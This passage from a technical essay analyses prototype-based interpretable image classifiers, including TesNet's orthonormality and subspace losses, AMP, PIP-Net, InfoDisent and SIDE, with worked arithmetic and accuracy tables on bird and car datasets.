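| | second | 3.929 | 0.889 | 3.492 |
| | third | 2.490 | 0.738 | 1.837 |
| | *total, all concepts* | | | 14.879 |

The vireo's best concept matches the goldfinch photograph almost as strongly as the goldfinch's own wing concept does. The model predicts goldfinch because the other goldfinch concepts also match, so no single row of the table explains the prediction. The three goldfinch concepts shown supply 16.725 of the 38.137 points, or 44 per cent.

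TesNet trains these weights much as ProtoPNet does, with a penalty that brings the weights for other classes' concepts close to zero. A class score therefore depends mainly on ten concepts in both networks. The designers chose that number, and it would still be ten if the vectors were not perpendicular.

### Perpendicular vectors within a class

The first of TesNet's extra training terms is the orthonormality loss. Write the ten concept vectors of class $c$ as the rows of a matrix $B^{(c)}$. The loss is

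$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{c} \big\| B^{(c)} B^{(c)\top} - I \big\|_F^2 .$$

The product $B^{(c)}B^{(c)\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of the class's vectors. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes the 1s on the diagonal, which are the dot products of each vector with itself, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of the remaining entries. A perpendicular pair adds nothing to this sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$, because the matrix contains every pair twice.

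Wang and colleagues justify this loss term by arguing that people identify a bird by its head, legs, tail and colour, which are concepts that hardly overlap in meaning. But the loss depends only on the angles between vectors, not on whether the vectors represent features such as the head or tail.

It is also a penalty, so training can balance it against other aims. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space (Supplementary Material)* gives its weight as 0.0001. If all ten vectors of every class were identical, the loss would be 90 per class and 18,000 for CUB, adding 1.8 to the total loss after weighting. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 200 species has a classification loss of about 5.3. If every pair within a class had a cosine of 0.1, the penalty would add only 0.018. The term therefore discourages duplicate vectors but barely penalises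 small overlaps.

### Distance between classes on the Grassmann manifold

The second extra term pushes whole classes apart. A class's ten vectors span a subspace, the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of the ten. The *Grassmann manifold* $\mathcal{G}(10, 64)$ is the set of all ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, so each class's subspace is a point on it.

Any subspace has infinitely many sets of perpendicular vectors that span it, in the way that one can draw a pair of perpendicular arrows on a sheet of paper at any angle. A distance between subspaces shouldn't depend on which set a class happens to use. The projection matrix $P_c = B^{(c)\top}B^{(c)}$, which maps any vector to its shadow in the subspace, is the same for all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two classes as

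$$d(c_1,c_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\| P_{c_1} - P_{c_2} \|_F = \sqrt{10 - \sum_{i,j} \big(b_i^{(c_1)} \cdot b_j^{(c_2)}\big)^2 } .$$

The distance is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ if they are perpendicular. The subspace separation loss is minus the sum of these distances over all pairs of classes.

This loss needs the orthonormality loss beside it, because on its own it would reward duplicate concept vectors, which TesNet was designed to prevent. The second form of the distance holds only while each class's vectors are orthonormal. If each class's ten vectors became identical, and the two classes' vectors were perpendicular to each other, the first form would give a distance of 10 instead of 3.16.

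Two further terms, compactness and separation, are adapted from ProtoPNet, with cosines in place of distances. Compactness rewards closeness to vectors of the same class, and separation penalises closeness to vectors of other classes. The printed formula for separation uses the smallest cosine, which appears to be a mistake for the largest, since the smallest belongs to the vector that is already furthest away. The last term is an ordinary classification loss.

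### Six perpendicular classes, and two hundred species

TesNet can separate concepts fully within a class, but concepts from different classes have to overlap, even though Wang and colleagues write that their two constraints make sure the concepts are disentangled. Each class's concepts span a ten-dimensional subspace. A 64-dimensional space has room for at most six such subspaces that are all perpendicular to one another, and the 128-dimensional space of the VGG versions has room for twelve. CUB has 200 species, and Stanford Cars, the other dataset in the paper, has 196 car models.

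How much they have to overlap follows from a standard inequality. For any $N$ vectors of length one in $D$ dimensions,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (b_i \cdot b_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{D}.$$

With 2,000 vectors in 64 dimensions, the sum is at least 62,500. The vectors' products with themselves contribute 1 each, or 2,000 in total, and perpendicular vectors of the same class contribute nothing. At least 60,500 must therefore come from pairs in different classes. There are 3,980,000 such pairs (counting each twice, as the sum does), so their squared cosines average at least 0.0152, which corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees.

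A single overlap of that size is slight, but there are so many that they add up. A patch that exactly matches one concept vector has a dot product of zero with the other nine vectors of the same class, while its squared dot products with the 1,990 vectors of other classes sum to more than 30 on average.

Two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/64, or 0.0156, and the best possible arrangement lowers this only to 0.0152. Random class subspaces are about 2.90 apart in Grassmann distance, and no arrangement of 200 of them can average more than 2.91. The subspace separation loss therefore can't produce a space much more disentangled than one with randomly placed classes. It can, however, keep similar species from crowding together. Ordinary training may well encourage such crowding, since many sparrows have nearly the same wing.

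Separating the concepts of different classes may be undesirable when those classes share features. If twenty sparrow species share a streaked brown wing, TesNet stores up to twenty versions of it, one per class, whereas a space with one direction per concept would store it once. The loss pushes these versions apart although they depict the same thing. A user who wants to know why a bird is one sparrow and not another would then see two streaked brown wings with different scores.

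*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the space as many dimensions as there are concepts, so there is room for all of them to be perpendicular. Each class has a fixed block of axes, and the axes themselves are the prototypes, which makes them perpendicular across all classes from the start. Training adjusts only the features. With ten prototypes per class, CUB would need 2,000 dimensions. At each cell of the grid, the values on all the axes share a total of 1, so one patch can't support two prototypes strongly. This doesn't guarantee 2,000 distinct visible features, because two prototypes can respond to neighbouring patches that both lie on the wing.

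### Do the angles survive when patches replace the vectors?

Like ProtoPNet, TesNet replaces each stored vector with a real training patch of the same class, but it picks the patch with the largest dot product instead of the nearest one:

$$b_j \leftarrow \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \text{patches of class } c} \; p^\top b_j .$$

This gives the explanation an exact meaning, since the vector used in the computation is that of the patch shown. But the rule replaces each concept vector separately and ignores the angles between them. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the class has three patches: (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The dot products of the first vector with these patches are 2, 0 and 3, and those of the second are 0, 2 and 3. The rule therefore replaces both vectors with (3, 3), and two perpendicular concepts become identical. This happens only because TesNet's dot product is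 larger for longer patches. Choosing by cosine would have picked (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are still perpendicular.

If TesNet's patches, like ProtoPNet's, have no negative coordinates, two of them can be perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both, because there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones. Ten patches from photographs of the same species are unlikely to have their positive values in completely separate sets of the 64 coordinates.

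The damage depends on how far the vectors move. The compactness term draws patches and concept vectors together, which should keep the move small for vectors that attract patches. But it doesn't require every vector to have a patch nearby, so a concept vector that few images use may move far. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacement can make networks of this family less accurate early in training and that the effect later subsides, which suggests that the moves get smaller. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about how replacement affects accuracy in ProtoPNet, but it doesn't cover the angles between vectors.

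Wang and colleagues may repeat the whole cycle several times, and in each new cycle the orthonormality loss can make the vectors closer to perpendicular again. But the last cycle ends by replacing the vectors, and after that only the final layer's weights change. The published procedure also rescales concept vectors to length one after each ordinary training step but lists no such rescaling after a replacement. The finished network may therefore have lost some of the orthonormality that the loss encouraged.

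### Where the accuracy comes from

Wang and colleagues trained TesNet, ProtoPNet and ordinary networks without prototypes on the same cropped bird photographs. They had rotated, skewed and flipped the photographs to increase the number per species from about 30 to 1,200. They also trained versions of TesNet without its two extra losses. The table gives the accuracy on CUB in per cent.

| Feature extractor | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | TesNet, neither loss | With orthonormality | With both losses |
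|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| VGG19 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| ResNet34 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| ResNet152 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 |

The full TesNet is more accurate than both ProtoPNet and the ordinary network with every extractor. Adding up the scores of three TesNets raises the accuracy to 86.2 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for three ProtoPNets.

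On average, TesNet is 4.2 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds. About 2.5 points of that gain appear before either loss is added. The orthonormality loss adds 0.15 points and the subspace separation loss adds 1.6. The orthonormality loss is the main justification for the word "disentangled", but it barely affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe its effect as a slight improvement of at most 0.7 points, which leaves out the drop from 81.6% to 80.3% with ResNet152.

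On Stanford Cars, the orthonormality loss lowers accuracy with three of the six extractors (from 89.7 to 88.8 with VGG16, from 90.0 to 89.2 with VGG19 and from 90.8 to 89.8 with ResNet152) and raises it by 0.2 to 0.6 points with the other three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the drop of up to a point in their supplement. Adding subspace separation then raises accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and the full TesNet reaches 90.3 to 92.6 per cent, compared with 87.7 to 89.5 for ProtoPNet. Unlike on birds, prototypes still lower accuracy somewhat here. With ResNet34, TesNet is 1.7 points below the ordinary network.

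The gains from subspace separation are larger and more regular than the size of the term would suggest. Its weight is 0.0000001, and CUB has 19,900 pairs of classes, so even if every pair could go from identical to perpendicular, the total loss would change by only about 0.006. A small term can still shift the concept vectors once the larger terms have levelled off, and the reported spread between runs, 0.1 to 0.3 points, is too small to explain a gain of nearly two. Wang and colleagues didn't test subspace separation without the orthonormality loss, so the table doesn't show how much it would achieve alone.

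TesNet without either loss differs from ProtoPNet in several ways, above all in its similarity measure. To study the effect of the similarity measure more directly, Willard and colleagues built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, and trained the original ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance and with cosine similarity on uncropped CUB photographs. Each variant got twelve GPU-days per feature extractor for an automatic search over settings such as learning rates and the number of prototypes per class. Equal search time matters because papers in this field rarely tune their own methods and the methods they compare against equally well, so a better result may come from better tuning rather than a better method.

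Cosine similarity did better than Euclidean distance with all six extractors. Even the first settings tried with cosine beat the best settings the search found for Euclidean distance. With ResNet50, the tuned cosine version reached 86.4 per cent. Picking the best model on the test images gives 87.0, but that figure is somewhat inflated. Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity probably accounts for a large part of TesNet's advantage. This is an inference, because they didn't retrain TesNet itself and their true cosine differs slightly from TesNet's dot product. But it fits the table above, where more than half of the gain comes before any disentangling loss is added.

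Later designers often combined cosine similarity with perpendicular prototypes, which makes it harder to tell their effects apart. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) splits each prototype into several parts and extends TesNet's loss to make all the parts within a class perpendicular. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) uses cosine similarity and an orthogonality loss for its standard ProtoPNets.

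### Three wings, or a wing, a head and plumage

The better argument for perpendicular vectors is that they give more varied explanations. Wang and colleagues compared ProtoPNet and TesNet on the same goldfinch photograph. ProtoPNet's three most important prototypes all show a wing, while TesNet's show a wing, a head and brown plumage, which clearly gives a reader more information. However, this is only one photograph, and TesNet's designers chose it.

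The correlation matrices in the supplement cover many more vectors. They compare ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are correlated, with two versions of TesNet: one without either disentangling loss, and one with only the orthonormality loss added back. The concept vectors are close to uncorrelated in both versions, and more so with the loss. Most of the contrast with ProtoPNet therefore exists without the orthonormality loss. It likely comes from the changes that also raised accuracy, such as replacing distances with dot products and fixing every vector's length at one.

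Wang and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that people recognise a class by a few concepts. They do not measure the size of explanations, either by counting active features or by counting the facts in a sufficient set. Soria and colleagues later measured sufficient sets for TesNet, and other researchers have asked people to rate its concepts.

In the goldfinch example, disentangling made the list of parts more varied but, on a rough check, no shorter. The three items shown for ProtoPNet are all wings and supply 14.924 of its 33.216 points, or 45 per cent of the score, while TesNet's three different parts supply 44 per cent. In either network, a user would need more than three items to see half of the score.

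Willard and colleagues shortened the list without using perpendicular vectors. They repeated their search for settings, this time rewarding a combination of accuracy and prototype quality. The quality measure included a sparsity score, which for ordinary prototypes is the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. The resulting ResNet50 network has 253 prototypes for 200 species, or little more than one per species, compared with ten in TesNet. Its accuracy is 86.2 per cent, only 0.2 points below the network they had tuned for accuracy alone. It uses ordinary prototypes, and their search applied an orthogonality loss only to prototypes with several movable parts.

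### Prototype collapse and a hard constraint

In *prototype collapse*, several prototypes of a class come to show the same thing, like ProtoPNet's three wings. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that this follows from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training after it already fits its training images. The features of all images in a class shrink towards the class average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles to one another. This helps lower the classification loss, which measures only how well the network tells classes apart. Jia and colleagues reason that if all patches of a class shrink to the average $\mu_c$, every prototype of the class will also move to $\mu_c$. The ten prototypes would then point in a single direction, and the classification loss would eventually outweigh a soft penalty such as TesNet's.

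They call the collapse geometrically inevitable, which seems too strong. In Wang and colleagues' own matrices, TesNet's concept vectors are close to uncorrelated even when trained without an orthonormality loss, although longer training might have changed that. The argument also implies that perpendicular prototypes wouldn't help. If every patch of a goldfinch really had the same vector, the head and wing would be indistinguishable, and each prototype could match either.

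Their network, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes it impossible for the prototypes of a class to overlap. It stores them as the columns of a matrix $U_c$ and keeps this matrix on the *Stiefel manifold*, the set of all matrices with orthonormal columns:

$$\mathrm{St}(D,K) = \{\, U \in \mathbb{R}^{D\times K} : U^\top U = I_K \,\}.$$

A point on the Grassmann manifold is a subspace, whereas a point on the Stiefel manifold is a particular set of perpendicular vectors. After each training step, AMP turns the changed columns back into an exactly orthonormal set. The score of class $c$ is

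$$z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_{c,k} \, \max_{p} \, (u_{c,k}^\top p)^2 ,$$

with a learned weight $\sigma_{c,k}$ for each prototype that can't be negative. Training starts with ten prototypes per class. A sparsity penalty subtracts a small fixed amount from each weight at every step and stops at zero, so prototypes that contribute little drop out completely.

Jia and colleagues recognise that making a class's concept vectors perpendicular doesn't determine which vectors to use, since the whole set can rotate within its subspace and stay perpendicular. Concept whitening uses labelled examples to choose the rotation. AMP instead adds two terms based on where prototypes respond in the image. One rewards each prototype for responding in a small area, and the other penalises two prototypes of the same class for responding in the same place. The second term addresses prototypes that repeat the same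 wing more directly than any condition on angles does.

AMP also avoids the problem with patch replacement, because it displays the training patch with the strongest response to each prototype without changing the prototype's vector. The vectors stay perpendicular, but the displayed patch only illustrates the vector used in the score. Because AMP squares the dot product, a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the prototype would score as high as one pointing in the same direction, which doesn't fit well with "this looks like that".

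The table shows results on CUB, with accuracies for ResNet50. Consistency measures how often a prototype activates on the same part of the bird, and stability measures how little its activation changes when noise is added to the image.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0 | 56.0 | 42.0 |
| TesNet | 86.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 |
| AMP | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 |
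| AMP without the hard constraint | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 |
| AMP without the prototype weights | 87.9 | 75.8 | 47.6 |

Jia and colleagues removed AMP's parts one at a time, and removing the hard constraint hurt most, lowering accuracy by 3.2 points on birds and 1.8 on cars (from 92.0 to 90.2). This effect is much larger than that of TesNet's orthonormality loss, and it is the best evidence so far that strict right angles are useful. However, AMP is built around the constraint. Its squared projections onto a subspace make more sense when the vectors that span the subspace are perpendicular, so removing the constraint may do more harm in AMP than elsewhere.

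AMP's explanations are shorter as well as more consistent. Most bird images have three active prototypes and most car images four, out of the original ten, and in a study with 50 participants AMP scored higher than ProtoPNet and TesNet for concise explanations. Making the prototypes perpendicular can't have produced the lower number by itself, because it doesn't remove any of them. The sparsity penalty on the weights removes six or seven. The penalty may be able to remove so many only because the remaining ones don't duplicate each other. Jia and colleagues could have checked this by counting the active prototypes in the version without the hard constraint, but they report only accuracy and quality scores for that version.

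## PIP-Net, which turns each dimension into an image part

Each coordinate of PIP-Net's embedding space is a prototype meant to stand for one image part. PIP-Net therefore stores no concept vectors, unlike TesNet and AMP, which store them and control the angles between them.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its motivation with clipart pictures of two children, who are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. A person would expect an explanation with two prototypes, one for the sun and one for the dog. But ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so it could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs, especially if it has few prototypes. The explanation would then contain only one prototype, but that prototype would have no single meaning.

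### From a patch to a single dimension

PIP-Net starts from a standard feature extractor, either ResNet50, which produces 2,048 numbers per patch, or the newer ConvNeXt-tiny, which produces 768. Nauta and colleagues changed the last layers to produce a finer grid than ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 cells, with 28 by 28 for ResNet50 and 26 by 26 for ConvNeXt. Each patch still nominally corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap.

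The network then applies a softmax to the $D$ numbers of each patch:

$$\hat z_d = \frac{e^{z_d}}{\sum_{k=1}^{D} e^{z_k}} .$$

The results are positive and sum to one, and the exponential turns a modest lead into a large one. Here are two made-up patches in a space with four dimensions:

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear patch, before | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Clear patch, after | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
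| Unclear patch, before | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Unclear patch, after | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The clear patch now belongs almost entirely to dimension 3, while the unclear patch is still spread over several dimensions. The softmax therefore allows a patch to belong to one dimension but doesn't guarantee it. With 768 dimensions, one value must exceed the others by more to produce a clear result. If the other 767 values were all 0, a value of 6 would become only 0.34, and a value of 10 would become about 0.97.

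The presence score of a dimension is its highest value over all patches of the image. This score depends on the direction of the axes, unlike the activations in ProtoPNet and TesNet.

### Two altered views of the same image

Training begins with ten passes through the images without class labels. For each image, the procedure makes two views that a person would still consider alike. According to *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), both views share any rotation, shearing or shift, and then each gets its own slight crop and random change of brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast. A given grid cell therefore shows roughly the same part of the bird in both views.

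The alignment loss rewards the network for assigning the two versions of a patch, $\hat z'$ and $\hat z''$, to the same dimension:

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(\hat z'_{h,w} \cdot \hat z''_{h,w}\big),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The dot product reaches 1, and the loss 0, only if both versions put their whole total on one and the same dimension. Suppose the two versions of each made-up patch above agree perfectly. The clear patch then has a loss of 0.05 and the unclear one a loss of 0.74. So the alignment loss does more than make the views agree: it also pushes each patch towards a single dimension.

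A network could cheat by assigning every patch of every image to dimension 1, which would bring the alignment loss to zero. A second term prevents this:

$$L_T = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b} p_{b,d}\Big) + \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $p_{b,d}$ is the presence score of dimension $d$ in image $b$ of the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If a dimension's presence scores add up to 0.01 over the batch, its term in the sum is 4.6. At a total of 1 the term falls to 0.27, and at 3 to 0.005. Every dimension therefore has to show up clearly somewhere in the batch, but showing up often barely lowers its term further. This suits real photographs, in which sky is much more common than a red crest.

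### A scoring sheet with few entries

Another 60 passes add the class labels, while both losses stay in place. The score of a class is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by that class's weight, and no weight can be negative. In this made-up example, the woodpecker class has three non-zero weights:

| Dimension | Presence score | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for starling |
|---|---|---|---|
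| red cap | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| barred back | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| white rump | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| yellow bill | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| blue sky | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The woodpecker scores 1.8 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.0 and the starling 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Two dimensions contribute to the woodpecker's score, and three contribute to the score of at least one class. Nauta and colleagues report both counts and leave out presence scores of 0.1 or less.

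The zeros come from an unusual way of computing class probabilities during training. Normally, a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. With scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the second class would already have a probability of 98 per cent, so training would gain little by removing the weights that contribute to the other two scores. PIP-Net instead replaces each score $s$ with $\log(s^2+1)$ before the softmax. The softmax's exponential cancels the logarithm, so the probability of a class is proportional to $s^2+1$. In the example, the second class's probability drops to 85 per cent, so training gains more by lowering the other scores.

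Any weight below 0.001 becomes exactly zero. The ban on negative weights probably produces zeros too, since a part that counts against a species can get no weight lower than zero. After training, the network drops the logarithm and uses the plain sum, which people can check by hand.

No term in this sum is negative, so an image without any known part scores close to zero for every class. The network can therefore leave an image unclassified when all its scores fall below a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs also accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

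### Accuracy, size and purity on birds

Nauta and colleagues compare PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and three networks designed to use fewer prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPShare prunes a trained ProtoPNet, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes from the start. The table shows the results on CUB, with PIP-Net's averaged over three runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in total | Per image, any class | Per image, predicted class | Purity |
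|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3 | 495 | 10 | 4 | 0.93 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet50 | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 5 | 0.65 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 202 | 8.3 | | 0.14 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7 | 400 | 400 | | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 202 | 202 | | 0.36 |

The drop from 2,000 items to 10 is partly due to different counting rules. ProtoPNet's count includes every prototype, however little it contributes, while PIP-Net's leaves out zero weights and faint matches. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for the predicted class, and the comparable number for PIP-Net is four or five. Guaranteeing the prediction takes more prototypes, an average of at least 18 on CUB in the PIP-Net that Soria and colleagues trained.

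Each class has slightly more weights than a single image uses. With ConvNeXt, 99.3 per cent of the 153,600 weights are zero, which leaves about 1,100 nonzero weights, or five to six per species. On Stanford Cars, the ConvNeXt version reaches 88.2 per cent accuracy with 515 prototypes in total and four per image for the predicted class. On the 37 pet breeds, it reaches 92.0 per cent with 172 prototypes in total and two per image for the predicted class. The method is the same in both cases, so some of the difference in explanation size must come from the task.

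Purity measures whether a prototype consistently matches the same part of the bird. CUB marks the centres of 15 parts in each photograph, and Nauta and colleagues treat the left and right versions of a part as the same. For each prototype, they take the ten images that match it best and check how often the matching patch contains the centre of the same part. PIP-Net scores far higher than the other networks with ConvNeXt but leads by much less with ResNet50, so much of its 0.93 purity depends on the feature extractor.

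The ConvNeXt network has 495 prototypes for twelve parts, counting left and right as one, or about 40 per part. Presumably most of them represent different appearances of a part, such as a striped wing and a plain black one. The purity score is computed for each prototype separately, so it doesn't show whether two prototypes represent the same wing. As in OPAL, the softmax doesn't prevent such duplicates.

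### One part per dimension, or sparse weights?

PIP-Net could shorten explanations because each dimension is supposed to stand for one part and most weights in the final layer are zero. The softmax alone doesn't limit the number of dimensions much, so most of the reduction has to come from the sparse final layer, at least in principle. A patch can give only one dimension a value above 0.5, but a 26-by-26 grid has 676 patches, so up to 676 of the 768 dimensions could be clearly present in one image. On ProtoPNet's coarser grid, the limit would be 49.

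Nauta and colleagues didn't test this by training a version without the softmax or the logarithm. Their one ablation measures purity after the label-free stage alone. Purity is 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet50 at that point, compared with 0.93 and 0.65 after full training. Training with class labels therefore makes the prototypes much purer, which is unexpected for a method whose main novelty is learning parts without labels.

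Some of that gain may come from dropping impure dimensions rather than learning purer ones. The final layer has not yet dropped any dimension at the end of the first stage, so the 0.60 seems to be an average over all 768. If the 273 dimensions that training later drops all had a purity of zero, the other 495 would already average 0.93. The dropped dimensions are unlikely to be quite that impure, but a dimension for leaves or sky matches no part of a bird and is of little use for telling species apart. The supplement also gives some evidence of learning, since it reports that the last passes mainly improve purity and have less effect on the number of zeros.

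According to the supplement, the label-free stage is also why the weights become sparse within a few passes. The supplement includes no comparison with a network that skipped this stage, so the claim is plausible but untested.

Carretero and colleagues later tested parts of this design by removing both the softmax over dimensions and the maximum over patches from OPAL. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the prototypes became markedly less consistent and less stable under noise. This suggests that such a softmax makes the items in an explanation more meaningful, although its share of the effect is unclear because both parts were removed at once. The test also measured the quality of the items rather than their number.

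*ProtoMask* (2025), which introduces a network that uses segmentation to find prototypes, compared several models on birds, dogs and cars. PIP-Net was the only one that reduced its total number of prototypes on every dataset. The others also had a sparsity penalty on their weights, but it didn't remove any prototypes. If the penalty covered only each prototype's weights for other classes, as in ProtoPNet, this is expected, because the prototype would keep the weight for its own class. The comparison shows that the form of the sparsity matters, but it gives little evidence about disentangling.

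### InfoDisent and SIDE, with and without sparse weights

A better test comes from two networks that give each dimension, or channel, its own part but treat the final weights differently. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, leave an existing network unchanged and train only a new head. The head first rotates the patches with an exactly orthogonal matrix. For each channel $K$, it then keeps only the most positive and the most negative value over all patches:

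$$\text{pool}(K) = \max(\mathrm{ReLU}(K)) - \max(\mathrm{ReLU}(-K)),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A last layer with non-negative weights adds up the results.

The rotation matters because of how the channels are pooled. An ordinary network averages each channel over the patches, and a linear head can undo any rotation of that average. It cannot do this when the pooling adds each channel's highest and lowest values, so training can favour axes on which single patches stand out. This pooling also means that a channel's value can depend on two places in the image. For example, a channel with extremes of 3 and −1 has a pooled value of 2. Struski and colleagues show users only the positive place, although the negative one lowered the score.

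InfoDisent loses less accuracy than PIP-Net, at least on cars. With ResNet50 it scores 92.9 per cent there, compared with 93.1 for the ordinary network and 86.5 for PIP-Net. It also works on ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, where it lowers one vision transformer's accuracy from 81.1 to 79.2 per cent and another's from 83.4 to 83.3.

Struski and colleagues measured the size of an explanation by counting how many channels supply 95 per cent of a class score, adding up contributions regardless of sign. InfoDisent needed clearly fewer channels than the ordinary networks on every dataset they tested, which they take as evidence that the rotation disentangles the channels. But the new head also changes the pooling and forbids negative weights, and either change could concentrate the score in fewer channels. They also measured linear correlation between channels, which fell in 9 of 14 comparisons,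 stayed the same in 3 and rose in 2. With ConvNeXt-Large on ImageNet, it rose from 3.0 to 8.7.

InfoDisent doesn't reduce a decision to a fixed number of prototypes, which its paper lists as a limitation. Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *SIDE*. SIDE builds on InfoDisent but trains the head with a loss that scores each class independently, and weights that reach zero stay there. It then prunes the weights, keeping the largest up to a chosen average of $A$ prototypes per class and setting the rest to zero. Pruning alone sharply reduces accuracy, but further training restores it. The table gives SIDE's results with ResNet50, along with PIP-Net's.

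| Network | CUB: accuracy | In total | Per image | Cars: accuracy | In total | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 83.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 92.9 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| SIDE | 82.7 | 310 | 6.3 | 92.8 | 360 | 7.9 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 86.5 | 669 | 11 |

SIDE and InfoDisent differ by at most 0.3 points of accuracy here, but InfoDisent uses about 300 times as many prototypes per image. Both give each channel its own part, so that property can't explain the difference in prototype count. InfoDisent's count of 2,048 again includes many tiny contributions, but it still uses more prototypes than SIDE when these are ignored. For one ImageNet photograph, InfoDisent had 21 prototypes above a threshold of 0.2, and its top four supplied only 30 per cent of the class score, while SIDE used four prototypes altogether.

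SIDE's advantage over PIP-Net in the table is less certain. For SIDE, Dubovik and colleagues count only the prototypes of the classes it predicts as likely, usually a single class, but for PIP-Net they list the count for all classes. For the predicted class alone, PIP-Net's count on CUB is 5.

In their tests on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from 50 species, InfoDisent has about 102,000 non-zero weights, or 2,048 per species. SIDE has 13,000 before pruning, or 260 per species, and 500 afterwards, or ten per species, which is the value the designers chose for $A$. The new training method reduced the number of non-zero weights about eightfold, and pruning reduced it another 26-fold. The pruned network also did better on a test of whether explanations cover all the evidence that matters.

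Clean channels may still help by allowing such heavy pruning without losing accuracy. Dubovik and colleagues don't report applying the same pruning to a head without the rotation and the special pooling, which would test this. Sharing channels between classes does keep the total low. One SIDE prototype for large, pointed ears serves the Chihuahua, the Basenji and the Pembroke corgi, whereas TesNet would store a separate one for each. On ImageNet, SIDE reaches 82.6 per cent accuracy, against 81.4 for InfoDisent and 83.4 for the ordinary network, and uses an average of 8.6 prototypes per image.

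### When one dimension stands for several things

The main criticism of PIP-Net is that a dimension may respond to several unrelated parts. Its softmax pushes each patch towards one dimension, but different patches can share that dimension. The alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself, so it would be just as low if every sun and every dog were assigned to dimension 1. The second loss only requires that dimension 1 appears somewhere. If suns and dogs are evidence for the same class, merging them doesn't hurt classification either, and it lets the classifier use one fewer weight.

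Training a network to give shorter explanations can therefore make the items in them less clear. The older networks in Nauta and colleagues' comparison roughly fit this pattern, since ProtoTree has a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes and less than a third of its purity. But PIP-Net with ConvNeXt is both smaller and purer than ProtoPNet, so shorter explanations don't have to be less clear. PIP-Net probably avoids the problem mainly because all 768 dimensions have to be used before training introduces the class labels, and because pretrained networks tend to treat similar-looking patches alike.

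How well this works depends on the measure. Purity is calculated from only a prototype's ten best matches. Carretero and colleagues measure consistency over all test images of a prototype's class, and PIP-Net scores 49.8 out of 100. This is lower than the 56.0 that Jia and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet, but the two papers may have used different settings, and a measure based on one class per prototype is poorly suited to prototypes that several classes share. PIP-Net had the highest stability under noise in the comparison, at 89.7, as expected given its training on altered views.

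*ProtoQuant* (2026) argues that the purity of 0.93 is due in large part to the finer grid and to retraining the whole feature extractor. A PIP-Net variant with the standard 7 by 7 grid, and with only the last stage of the extractor retrained, had a purity of 0.35. Because the variant changes both the grid and the retraining, it is unclear which matters more. The result does show that the softmax and its losses don't produce clean parts on their own.

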